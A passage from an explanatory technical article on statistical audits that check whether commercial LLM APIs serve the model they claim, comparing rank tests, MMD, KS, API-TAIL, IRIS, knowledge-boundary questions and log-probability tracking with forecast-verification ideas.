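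The forecaster needs a good estimate of the noise. In the fifth experiment the observations were exact, so adding noise was a mistake that hid part of a real fault by lowering the counts in the outer bins.

### Why identical weights give different text

The mismatch comes from the reference model, which may run under different conditions from an honest provider's copy. There is no measurement error, because an auditor receives the API's text exactly.

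The smallest differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 equals 100 if added from left to right, but 101 if the two small numbers are added first. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of additions. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which says nearly all model APIs give inconsistent answers to the same request mainly because the load, and therefore the batch size, varies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that users often can't control the hardware either.

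In an example from *BlockLock* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered the same prompt repeatedly, always choosing the most likely token. At the 280th token, one candidate's raw score changed from 24.625 to 24.5. That reversed the order of the two leading candidates, and the responses diverged from there. The change of 0.125 is the smallest step that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent at that size.

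Software defaults can matter much more. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five inference engines, the programs that run a model, with a reference program, using the same weights, prompts, requested settings and graphics card. The largest gap was for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which solved 78.47% of a set of school mathematics problems with the reference program and 61.87% with the engine Ollama. Three other engines scored within a quarter of a percentage point of the reference.

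Ollama applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, and inserted an extra start token into the prompt. In separate tests, switching off the penalty raised accuracy by 11.67 points and removing the token raised it by 7.35. A provider could use such an engine without knowing about either default.

These benchmarks ran at a temperature of zero, where a tiny difference can change which token is chosen. A rank test at that temperature would be unfair to honest providers. All the reference responses would normally be identical and score 0, so any response with a changed token would rank above all of them. If rounding changed the response on one prompt in five, an honest provider would have about an even chance of failing after 35 queries.

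At ordinary temperatures, rounding matters far less. Pape and colleagues found that, for most engines, the log-probability of the leading token typically differed from the reference by less than 0.01. If a prompt has two equally likely one-token answers, a difference of 0.01 changes a probability of 0.5 to 0.505. By the 0.46/D rule, detecting that change would take about 55,000 queries. Even if 30 such tokens all shifted in the same direction, detection would take about 1,700. If an honest provider fails a 100-query audit, the cause is therefore more likely to be different decoding settings or a different prompt than different rounding.

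### What live endpoints showed

Zhu and colleagues audited models at three commercial providers, Nebius, Novita and Hugging Face, against reference copies running on a local A6000 graphics card. As a control, they tested the same models on a local A100. The table gives the percentage of audits in which each test rejected equality.

| Model | Served by | Rank test | MMD | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
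| Llama-3.2-3B | local A100 | 9.4% | 14.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Nebius | 96.2% | 94.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Novita | 98.8% | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | local A100 | 5.8% | 13.8% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Hugging Face | 18.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | local A100 | 6.0% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Nebius | 31.2% | 43.2% | 0.8% |

Zhu and colleagues count a difference as significant if a test rejects in more than half of the audits, which is a lenient standard for a test at the 5% level. Gemma at Nebius passes by that standard, but the rank test rejected it five times as often as it rejected the local copy on the A100, and about as often as it would reject the 8-bit Llama. If the difference is a tilt, the test would need roughly 370 queries to detect it with 80% power.

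Llama at both providers clearly differed from the reference. If the histogram is tilted, the rejection rates correspond to a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations in the log-rank score, compared with about 0.6 for the 4-bit Llama and 0.15 for the 8-bit one. But a legitimate change of settings could produce the same shift. In the earlier example with four possible tokens and 30-token responses, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the average score by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. The audit is therefore good evidence that the two services did not match the reference deployment, but not that either provider had substituted another model.

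### One missing space

The test results differed most for Mistral at Hugging Face, where MMD rejected equality in every audit and the rank test rejected it in only 19%. Zhu and colleagues traced the difference to a leading space that the reference responses included and the API consistently left out.

Their MMD test compares two responses character by character, so losing the first character shifts every later one by one position. For example, "The answer" and " The answer", which starts with a space, don't match at any position. When the researchers restored the missing space, the test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

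A leading space doesn't change the log-rank score if the scoring software turns the first word into the same token with or without it. If the software produces a different token, the score could change a lot. For example, a first token ranked 50th by the reference model would add 0.13 to the average over 30 tokens. That is about 1.4 standard deviations in the four-token example, which the rank test would detect quickly.

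Zhu and colleagues present the rank test's result as robustness to minor decoding mismatches. This robustness helps an auditor who only wants to know which model is running, because a missing space is almost no evidence about the weights. But their null hypothesis also covers the exact text, and the API never produced the leading space. MMD therefore correctly rejected the hypothesis, and the rank test usually missed a real difference.

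Some customers would notice that difference. A program that adds the response to the end of an unfinished sentence would run two words together. In Python, spaces at the start of a line determine which block of code the line belongs to, so removing one can break a program.

The rank test also doesn't reliably separate harmless differences from harmful ones. It misses any difference that leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, which could be an omitted space or, as in the earlier medicine example, the opposite advice. The auditor can check formatting separately. If all 100 reference responses to a prompt begin with a space and the API response doesn't, that one response is strong evidence of a formatting difference. The auditor can report the difference, restore the space and test the rest of the text.

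### A null hypothesis that allows several settings

A composite null hypothesis lets the auditor accept more than one honest deployment. The auditor lists a set C of legitimate configurations, each a combination of settings such as temperature, penalties, system prompt and numerical precision. The null hypothesis is that the claimed model produced all the responses under one configuration in C.

Drawing the references from a mixture of these configurations, as the forecasters' remedy would suggest, doesn't work well because a provider usually keeps the same settings for every request, whereas a thermometer's random error changes with each reading. Suppose three equally common configurations shift the log-rank scores by −0.4, 0 and +0.4 standard deviations. An honest provider using the third would fail an ordinary 100-query audit about 97% of the time. Mixing the references would lower this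 only to about 95%, because the provider's scores would still be consistently higher than average.

The auditor can instead raise the cut-off until an honest provider using any configuration in C rarely fails. For each configuration, the auditor simulates honest audits and finds the value of ω² that only 5% of them exceed, then uses the largest of these values. This protects honest providers, but it can make partial substitution undetectable:

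1. With 200 queries, allowing for a shift of 0.4 standard deviations raises the cut-off for ω² from 0.46 to about 5.
2. At q = 0.1, the earlier blatant substitute gives an average ω² of only about 0.8, far below the new cut-off.
3. Sending more queries doesn't help, because the cut-off and the average ω² both grow roughly in proportion to n.
4. A shift of 0.19 standard deviations has the same CvM distance as that substitution, 0.0033. If C includes any configuration with a larger shift, the recalibrated test can't reliably detect 10% substitution in a provider that otherwise uses the reference settings, however many queries the auditor sends.

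In the four-token example, changing the temperature from 0.5 to 0.55 causes a shift of 0.19 standard deviations. *API-TAIL*, which the company TokenRhythm Technologies published in October 2026 to propose its own audit, included temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 in C when the reference temperature was 0.5. The rank test's power of 0.00 there is therefore unsurprising.

### Adjusting the temperature before looking for outliers

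*API-TAIL* tries to remove the effect of honest settings before it looks for a substitute. It measures each response by its surprisal, the sum of the negative logarithms of its token probabilities, which is high when the text is unlikely. It then compares this sum with what the claimed model would normally produce at temperature T:

z(T) = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²), summed over the tokens of the response

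Here s is a token's surprisal, and H and σ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal at that position if the claimed model had drawn the token at temperature T. In the four-token example, a 30-token response has an expected surprisal of 38.4 with a standard deviation of 2.3, so z reaches 3 at a total surprisal of about 45.4. If a real model gave one token a probability of 1 in 10,000, that token would contribute 9.2 instead of the usual 1.3, enough to push an otherwise average response past z = 3.

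The audit has four steps:

1. Calculate z for every API response at each temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01.
2. Choose the one temperature for the whole batch at which the z values add up to nearly zero.
3. Count the responses with z above 3 at that temperature.
4. Flag the provider if the count is higher than the threshold, which comes from simulated honest audits under every configuration in C.

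If the provider has only changed the temperature, step 2 finds the new temperature and few responses remain unusual. If a substitute answers 10% of requests, the other 90% keep the fitted temperature close to the true one, so the substitute's responses can still look unusual. On short Qwen responses, 10% substitution raised the average fitted temperature from 0.50 to 0.57. The thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 unusual responses out of 200.

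Mei and colleagues tested the method on two claimed models, with short responses of up to 30 tokens and long ones of up to 400. The set C contained 16 to 19 configurations, depending on the model and response length. The table shows the power to detect 10% substitution with 200 queries. The substitutes were an earlier Qwen release and a sibling of the claimed Gemma model that uses only part of its network for each token.

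| Claimed model | Responses | *API-TAIL* | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | short | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | short | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | long | 0.69 | not compared | not compared |
| Gemma-4-31B | long | 1.00 | not compared | not compared |

Doubling the number of queries to 400 raised the power for short Qwen responses from 0.33 to 0.62. Keeping 200 queries but halving the substitution rate to 5% lowered the power from 0.33 to 0.09.

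The temperature adjustment accounts for much of the advantage. When Mei and colleagues fixed T at 1, their own method's power fell to zero in three of the four cases. They didn't fit a temperature for the rank test, although an auditor could do so and then draw the reference responses at that temperature. The auditor would then have to simulate a new cut-off, because the references would depend on the API's responses. The comparison shows that the existing rank test performs badly with a wide null hypothesis, but a different test based on ranks might still work.

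### Honest endpoints and missed substitutes

To measure false alarms, Mei and colleagues collected responses from 26 endpoints they considered honest, 17 for Qwen and 9 for Gemma, and used them to simulate 4,000 audits of each endpoint. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 3.5% for short Qwen responses, 0.2% for long Qwen responses, 0.3% for short Gemma responses and 6.9% for long Gemma responses, all below their limit of 10%.

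The researchers judged each endpoint's honesty from provider information and a 20-prompt check that the temperature setting worked. They did not inspect the weights. If an endpoint had replaced the model on too few requests for *API-TAIL* to detect, it would have looked like another success. The results still show that the method can tolerate a range of real deployments even when their settings are unknown.

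That tolerance depends on listing the right settings. When Mei and colleagues removed the five configurations with penalties from C, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint, which used a penalty, rose to 26.9% on short responses. An auditor who didn't know about the penalty would have falsely accused the developer at that rate.

Including a default system prompt in C also did not cover every system prompt. One Qwen provider documents that it adds its own, and *API-TAIL* flagged it in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones. *API-TAIL* groups this provider separately from the 26 endpoints. Whether these are false alarms depends on whether the customer agreed to the prompt.

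On long responses, the method easily detected the earlier Qwen release when one provider served it, with a power of 0.98 at 25% substitution and 200 queries. But when the same release came from its developer's platform, power never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 queries. The way a provider serves a substitute can therefore make it as hard to detect as a similar model would be.

Mei and colleagues also include in C some 4-bit versions of the claimed model, the substitution that worries customers most. A provider that secretly used one of these versions would therefore pass at least about 95% of audits by design. Zhu and colleagues count such versions as substitutes. Among real endpoints with 4-bit weights, those serving Qwen almost always passed, but in audits with long responses, *API-TAIL* flagged five Gemma endpoints between 2% and 53% of the time. Some of these five also ignored the temperature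 setting or added a system prompt, so quantization may not have been the only cause.

### Choosing a score that ignores settings

An auditor can also use the rank test with a different score. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, ranks responses by how strongly a classifier attributes them to the claimed model rather than to one of ten others. The test uses the corrected rank formula and combines the ranks from several turns of a conversation.

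In experiments with local models, Tian changed the temperature, limited sampling to the more likely tokens, added a system prompt or switched to 8-bit weights. With the classifier score, the test rejected 0% to 14% of sessions, compared with 5% to 7% when only the random draws changed. With the average log-likelihood as the score, the test rejected every session in which the temperature had changed. The ranks came from the same kind of calculation in both cases, so the choice of score determined whether a new temperature counted as a different model.

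Experiments show that the classifier tolerates some differences in settings, but the proof that ranks are uniform still requires the settings to match. A new system prompt that changed the writing style more than those tested could cause more false alarms, and a substitute model with a similar style could escape detection.

Settings that match at first may later differ. In an earlier run, Tian collected the references two to four days after the API responses, and the test rejected 3 of 24 honest sessions. Tian attributes this to the delay, but a test at the 5% level would reject at least three of 24 honest sessions by chance about 12% of the time. When the references come from another API, it is still sensible to collect them at the same time as the responses, since that API's provider may update the model. An auditor with local weights can keep the reference copy unchanged, but has to record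 which version the provider claims to serve.

### Deciding what to test

Before the audit, the auditor has to decide whether to test the exact deployment or only the model's identity. If a customer pays for 16-bit weights at a stated temperature, the ordinary rank test is appropriate, and a provider that uses other settings should fail. If the customer only wants the named model to answer every request, C should include the settings the customer would accept. Either way, the auditor should publish the accepted settings with the result, because a failure could otherwise mean anything from an undocumented penalty to a different model.

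The auditor can run the ordinary rank test and *API-TAIL* on the same 200 responses, each at the 2.5% level. If only the rank test rejects, plausible explanations include different settings, a 4-bit copy and a substitute that *API-TAIL* can't detect. To look for the cause, the auditor can draw new references locally under other settings. If a temperature of 0.6 makes the histogram flat, the next step is to repeat the test at that temperature with fresh queries. Trying 18 configurations on the old responses and keeping the flattest histogram would favour the provider, much as unnecessary noise hid a real fault in the experiments by Saetra and colleagues.

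A provider can make the audit easier by publishing its precision, default penalties and system prompt. The auditor can then run the reference model with those settings and use the ordinary cut-off of 0.46. In the example with shifts of up to 0.4 standard deviations, the auditor could again detect 10% substitution by a blatant substitute.

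## Other tests that see what a flat histogram misses

Forecasters usually report several other checks alongside a rank histogram, because those checks may reveal a fault that leaves the ranks evenly spread.

### What forecasters report beside the histogram

A reliability diagram checks stated probabilities. It groups days by the forecast probability of an event, such as frost, and plots how often the event happened in each group against that probability. If the probabilities are right, the points lie on the diagonal. In the simulation with Hamill's three students, if the event is an observed value above zero, it happens about 80% of the time when the student on duty gives it an 84% chance, and about 95% of the time when the student gives it a 98% chance. The climatological forecaster gives it a 50% chance every day, and it happens half the time, so that forecaster's diagram has a single point,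 on the diagonal.

A quantile plot checks marginal calibration, described earlier, at each percentile. Gneiting and colleagues plot each percentile of the averaged forecast minus the same percentile of the observed values. For the unfocused forecaster, the 90th percentile is 2.03 in the averaged forecast and 1.81 in the observed values.

Sharpness means how narrow the forecasts are. It concerns the forecasts alone, so a narrow forecast may simply be overconfident. A proper scoring rule combines sharpness and calibration in one number. It sets a penalty from the issued distribution and the observed value, and it is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by issuing the distribution that the value really comes from. Two common rules are:

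- The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the observed value.
- The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the observed value, minus half the average distance between two draws from the forecast.

Gneiting and colleagues calculated both for 10,000 simulated days:

| Forecaster | Width of central 90% range | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
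|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

For a normal forecast with variance v, the logarithmic score is

½ ln(2πv) + (observed value − centre)² / (2v)

The second term averages ½ for both the ideal and the climatological forecaster, because each one's variance equals its average squared error. The PIT can't distinguish these two forecasters because it also measures the error relative to the forecast's width. The first term grows with that width. The climatological variance is twice the ideal one, which adds ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, to the average penalty. By the same formula, the forecaster who mistakes warm days for cold ones has an average penalty of 2.22, even though the histogram is exactly flat.

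The worse forecaster can get the lower penalty on a single day. If μ is −1 and the observed value is 1, the ideal forecaster's penalty is 2.92 and the climatological forecaster's is 1.52, so they should be compared over many days.

### Why an auditor can't use the score directly

Scoring rules rank competing forecasts of the same observations. An average score of 1.41 means little by itself, because it depends on how unpredictable the weather is. An auditor, however, has only one reference model and wants to judge the sampler that produced the responses.

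Although the logarithmic score is proper, an altered model can score better than an authentic copy. Suppose an auditor calculates the average logarithmic score of the API's responses under the reference model. In the earlier example with four possible tokens, an authentic copy averages 1.28 per token and a copy at half the temperature averages 1.14, where lower is better. A provider that always returned the most likely token would get the best score, 0.92. The auditor would have to compare the API's average with that of the reference model's own responses and treat a gap in either direction as evidence of alteration.

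The excess penalty is more useful. It is the expected score for forecasting P when the truth is Q, minus the expected score for forecasting Q. It is never negative, and it is zero if P and Q are equal. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) explains that for kernel scores, a family that includes the CRPS, this excess can be interpreted as a squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), statisticians originally devised the MMD to test whether two samples come from the same distribution.

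An auditor can estimate the excess for a single prompt by requesting a second response to it. A forecaster can't do the same for a single day, because the estimate requires knowing how much two observed values from that day would differ, and each day yields only one.

### How the MMD test works

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied the MMD to API audits. Their test needs a kernel, which is a measure of similarity between two responses. They count the positions at which both responses have the same token, or the same character if the API returns only text. The test compares responses only if they answer the same prompt:

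MMD = average similarity of two reference responses + average similarity of two API responses − 2 × average similarity of one of each

In the medicine example, the MMD is above zero although the log-rank histogram stays flat. The reference model begins with "Probably" 60% of the time and ends with "not" 85% of the time, while the target begins with "Probably" 85% of the time and ends with "not" 60% of the time. Two responses from the same model match at 1.265 of the two positions on average, but a reference response and a target response match at only 1.14. The MMD is therefore 1.265 + 1.265 − 2 × 1.14 = 0.25.

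To get a p-value, the auditor can repeatedly draw two sets of responses from the reference model and see how large the MMD becomes by chance. Shuffling the labels "reference" and "API" among the collected responses instead takes less compute, but may reduce power.

The string kernel also misses some changes. The appendix to *Model Equality Testing* shows that the MMD is zero whenever both models use each token equally often at each position, even if they combine the tokens differently. Suppose another target answers "Probably not" 60% of the time, "Definitely not" 25% and "Definitely fine" 15%. Its answers still begin with "Probably" 60% of the time and end with "not" 85% of the time, so the MMD is zero, even though "Definitely fine" has become three times as common. By the 0.46/D rule, the rank test would detect this change after about 140 queries.

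A kernel that counts only identical responses does not have this blind spot, but sampled responses are rarely identical. In one experiment with 4-bit copies and Wikipedia prompts in five languages, that kernel had a power of 0.05, compared with 0.93 for the position-by-position kernel.

### What it found in 2024

Gao and colleagues first tested the method on five models and altered versions of them, using 25 Wikipedia prompts and an average of ten responses per prompt. The altered versions had lower numerical precision or a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. The median power was 77.4%, but it varied widely. For 8-bit weights, it was 79% with Llama-3 8B and only 8% with Llama-3.1 8B.

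A study in summer 2024 audited 31 endpoints that served four Llama models at nine providers. An endpoint failed only if its responses differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Eleven failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and the responses from its Llama-3 8B differed from those of the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Sample responses suggested that Perplexity's version gave less varied output than the original, which a sampling setting could explain without a change of model.

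Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no audited provider saw the results before publication. The figures describe the services as they were in 2024, and one provider, Anyscale, withdrew its endpoints during data collection.

Partial substitution also weakens the MMD test because, like the rank test, it squares the gaps between the two models. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed responses from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with responses from their 8-bit copies. When 20% of the responses came from the copies, the test's power was about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate.

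### Ten prompts or a hundred

Zhu and colleagues queried 100 prompts once each for the rank test and ten prompts ten times each for MMD, so their comparison reflects how they divided the queries among prompts as well as which statistic they used.

We can separate the two by using ranks for both. In the first design, the auditor pools one rank from each prompt. In the second, the auditor uses ten prompts, ranks every response against fresh references, calculates ω² for each prompt and adds up the results. The table gives approximate power.

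| Difference between target and reference | Calls | One response per prompt | Ten prompts, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 0.3 standard deviations higher on every prompt | 100 | 80% | 45% |
| Half a standard deviation higher on half the prompts, lower on the rest | 100 | 7% | 90% |
| Highest possible rank on 5% of prompts, no change elsewhere | 100 | 15% | 43% |
| The same | 1,000 | 85% | 43% |

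Repeated responses to each prompt reveal differences that cancel out across prompts, just as splitting the prompts into groups does. They also help in a small audit when the change is severe but rare, since ten responses to one affected prompt are conclusive. But a sample of ten prompts, like the ten topics in the earlier example, will usually miss such a change, and collecting more responses to the same prompts doesn't help. Gao and colleagues likewise found that power rose with the number of prompts when they kept ten responses for each.

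Besides the problem with cached replies, repetition has another practical cost, which is that a provider can easily notice ten identical requests.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also uses repeated responses. It runs a chi-square test on each prompt and combines the p-values with the Cauchy combination test, because a provider that recognises some audit prompts may leave evidence on only a few prompts. The method converts each p-value to tan(π(½ − p)), averages the results and converts the average back to a p-value. If one of ten prompts has a p-value of 0.0001 and the others all have 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.001, so the nine uninformative prompts don't hide the evidence from the other one.

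### Why the KS test rejects too rarely

The KS test pools the scores instead of ranking them within prompts. With 100 API scores and 10,000 reference scores, the usual cut-off at the 5% level is a gap of about 0.137 between the two cumulative distributions.

That cut-off is too high because both pools use the same 100 prompts, as explained earlier. The more typical scores differ between prompts, the larger the error. If these differences account for half the variance of the scores, the typical gap near the median shrinks by about 18% and the false-alarm rate drops from 5% to roughly 1%. If they account for 80%, the rate is well below 0.1%. The rates of 0% to 0.4% that Zhu and colleagues measured on a second graphics card fit this explanation.

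The earlier simulation for several scores would give the right cut-off, but it wouldn't recover the information that pooling discards. In the four-prompt example, the response to prompt D scored 0.44, higher than all its references, but it would look ordinary in a pool with the scores from prompt C.

Pooling scores can reveal differences that pooling ranks hides. If the target scores even higher on prompts where scores are typically high, and even lower on the rest, the high and low ranks largely cancel, but the pooled scores spread out. Checking the pooled scores is the auditor's version of a marginal calibration check, which the unfocused forecaster failed.

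### Random strings and the cost of partial substitution

In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues introduced IRIS, an audit that prompts a model for random coin flips, digits or short strings. Language models are poor at producing random output, and their biases differ. The auditor collects labelled responses from a trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier on 179 features, such as how often each symbol occurs and how often it repeats. A response scores high if the classifier gives a low probability that the claimed model wrote it.

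Before contacting the suspect API, IRIS estimates how many queries the test will need. It uses a small pilot to measure how often batches of one to four responses from the two models would be ranked in the wrong order. If this error rate is 20% for one response and halves with each extra response, for example, it falls below 1% at six. IRIS then adds a margin for uncertainty in the pilot. In tests on six Qwen models, this method met its accuracy target for 87% of model pairs, using about nine queries on average. Using a fixed number of queries for every pair, also about nine, met the target for 73%.

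For partial substitution, IRIS counts tells, which are responses with a score above a chosen threshold. The cost depends on how often the genuine model produces them. Suppose 80% of the substitute's responses are tells and the auditor wants 80% power:

| Genuine responses that are tells | Queries at q = 0.1 | Queries at q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 40 |
| 5% | 70 | 250 |

If the genuine model almost never produces a tell, a single one is enough to reject. The auditor only has to wait for the substitute to answer, so the number of queries needed grows as 1/q. If the genuine model often produces tells, the auditor has to detect a small excess over the expected count. Chance variation in the count grows with the square root of the number of queries, so the number needed grows roughly as 1/q².

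Among commercial models, Zhang and colleagues found that the number of queries needed to separate honest from mixed batches was roughly proportional to 1/q, where q is the substitution rate. For pairs that the classifier could tell apart, the median was about 64 queries at q = 5%, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. Batches counted as separated if the test ranked the two correctly 95% of the time. The version of IRIS they recommend for real audits limits false alarms more strictly and needs queries in proportion to 1/q². With 80 queries at q = 30%, it had an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. The average power excludes 54 of the 272 pairs, which were too hard to distinguish, often because the models were closely related.

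The same idea can improve the rank test. The Cramér–von Mises statistic needs about 140 queries to have a 50% chance of detecting a blatant substitute at q = 0.1. With m = 100, a genuine response outranks all its references only about 1% of the time, so the auditor could count the responses that do. Rejecting the API when there are at least two in 30 queries gives a false-alarm rate of 3.6% and a power of 85%. *API-TAIL* also counts unusual responses, after adjusting for temperature.

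IRIS is designed to ignore changes in temperature. Its main weakness is that its requests for random strings don't look like ordinary traffic, so a provider could send them to the genuine model.

### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary factual questions instead. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and no model answers very obscure questions consistently. On some questions between these extremes, one model gives the same answer each time, sometimes a wrong one, while other models give different answers. The auditor finds such questions by querying the official API, so the method also works for proprietary models.

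The auditor then repeats the questions to the official API to measure how often its answers change, and uses an upper confidence bound on that rate as the mismatch rate allowed for an honest provider. For GPT-5.4, 1.6% of 317 answers changed, which gives a bound of about 4%. A reseller with about 20 or more mismatches would fail a binomial test against that bound.

The method detected all 155 substitutions that could save a provider money or effort, with no false alarms in 16 honest trials. Later tests on newer models added 28 honest trials, also without a false alarm. The 44 honest trials are consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. In simulations of partial substitution, two rounds of questions reached 95% power at substitution rates between 15% and 55%, depending on the models.

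Fang and colleagues also changed the system prompt, the temperature and the supporting documents given to the model. Their method raised no false alarms in 30 honest trials, while IRIS raised 6 and the MMD test 29. The MMD test is meant to detect changed settings, so its false alarms count less against it. Factual questions could miss a change in the model's style or temperature, because the model might still recall most of the same facts.

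### Reading the probabilities directly

Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the software used to draw each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly requests a single token, averages each candidate token's log-probability and uses a permutation test to detect changes over time. The method detected a single step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, because the auditor reads the probabilities instead of estimating them from samples. Estimating them took about 55,000 queries in the earlier example with two equally likely answers.

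Many APIs don't provide these numbers. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that four of the 11 providers they listed, including Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock, returned none. A dishonest provider could also return false numbers.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) gets much of this sensitivity from text alone. Its method, B3IT, searches for prompts where two tokens are tied as the most likely, then samples them at a very low temperature. If a small change to the model moves the probabilities at temperature 1 from 0.5 each to 0.505 and 0.495, the split at temperature 0.01 becomes 88 to 12. About ten queries would then give an even chance of detecting the change. Rounding differences between honest deployments can shift the probabilities nearly as much, so B3IT is better suited to monitoring one endpoint over time than to comparing it with a local copy.

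### The methods compared

| Method | Access needed | Typical queries | Differences it detects | Differences it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank test | Text, local weights | 100, one per prompt | Shifts in typical wording that most prompts share | Shifts that cancel between prompts, or that leave the score unchanged |
| MMD | Text, reference responses | 250, ten per prompt | Changed token frequencies on individual prompts | New combinations of tokens with the same frequencies, low substitution rates |
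| KS on pooled scores | Text, local weights | 100, one per prompt | Changes in the overall distribution of scores | Shifts that are small beside the variation between prompts |
| *API-TAIL* | Text, local weights | 200 | Individual responses that are unusual at any temperature | Closely related substitutes, any version the auditor has accepted |
| IRIS | Text, trusted endpoint, samples from likely substitutes | About 10 for full substitution, 80 at q = 0.3 | A different model, and roughly how often it answers | Close relatives, temperature changes, providers that recognise the requests |
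| Knowledge-boundary questions | Text, official API | 105 to 681 questions | A model that recalls different facts | Changes in style or settings that leave recall intact |
| B3IT | Text, temperature control, earlier responses | Repeated one-token requests | Very small changes over time | A substitute already in place when monitoring began |
| Log-probability tracking | Returned log-probabilities, earlier responses | Repeated one-token requests | Changes as small as one step of fine-tuning | A substitute already in place, falsified log-probabilities |
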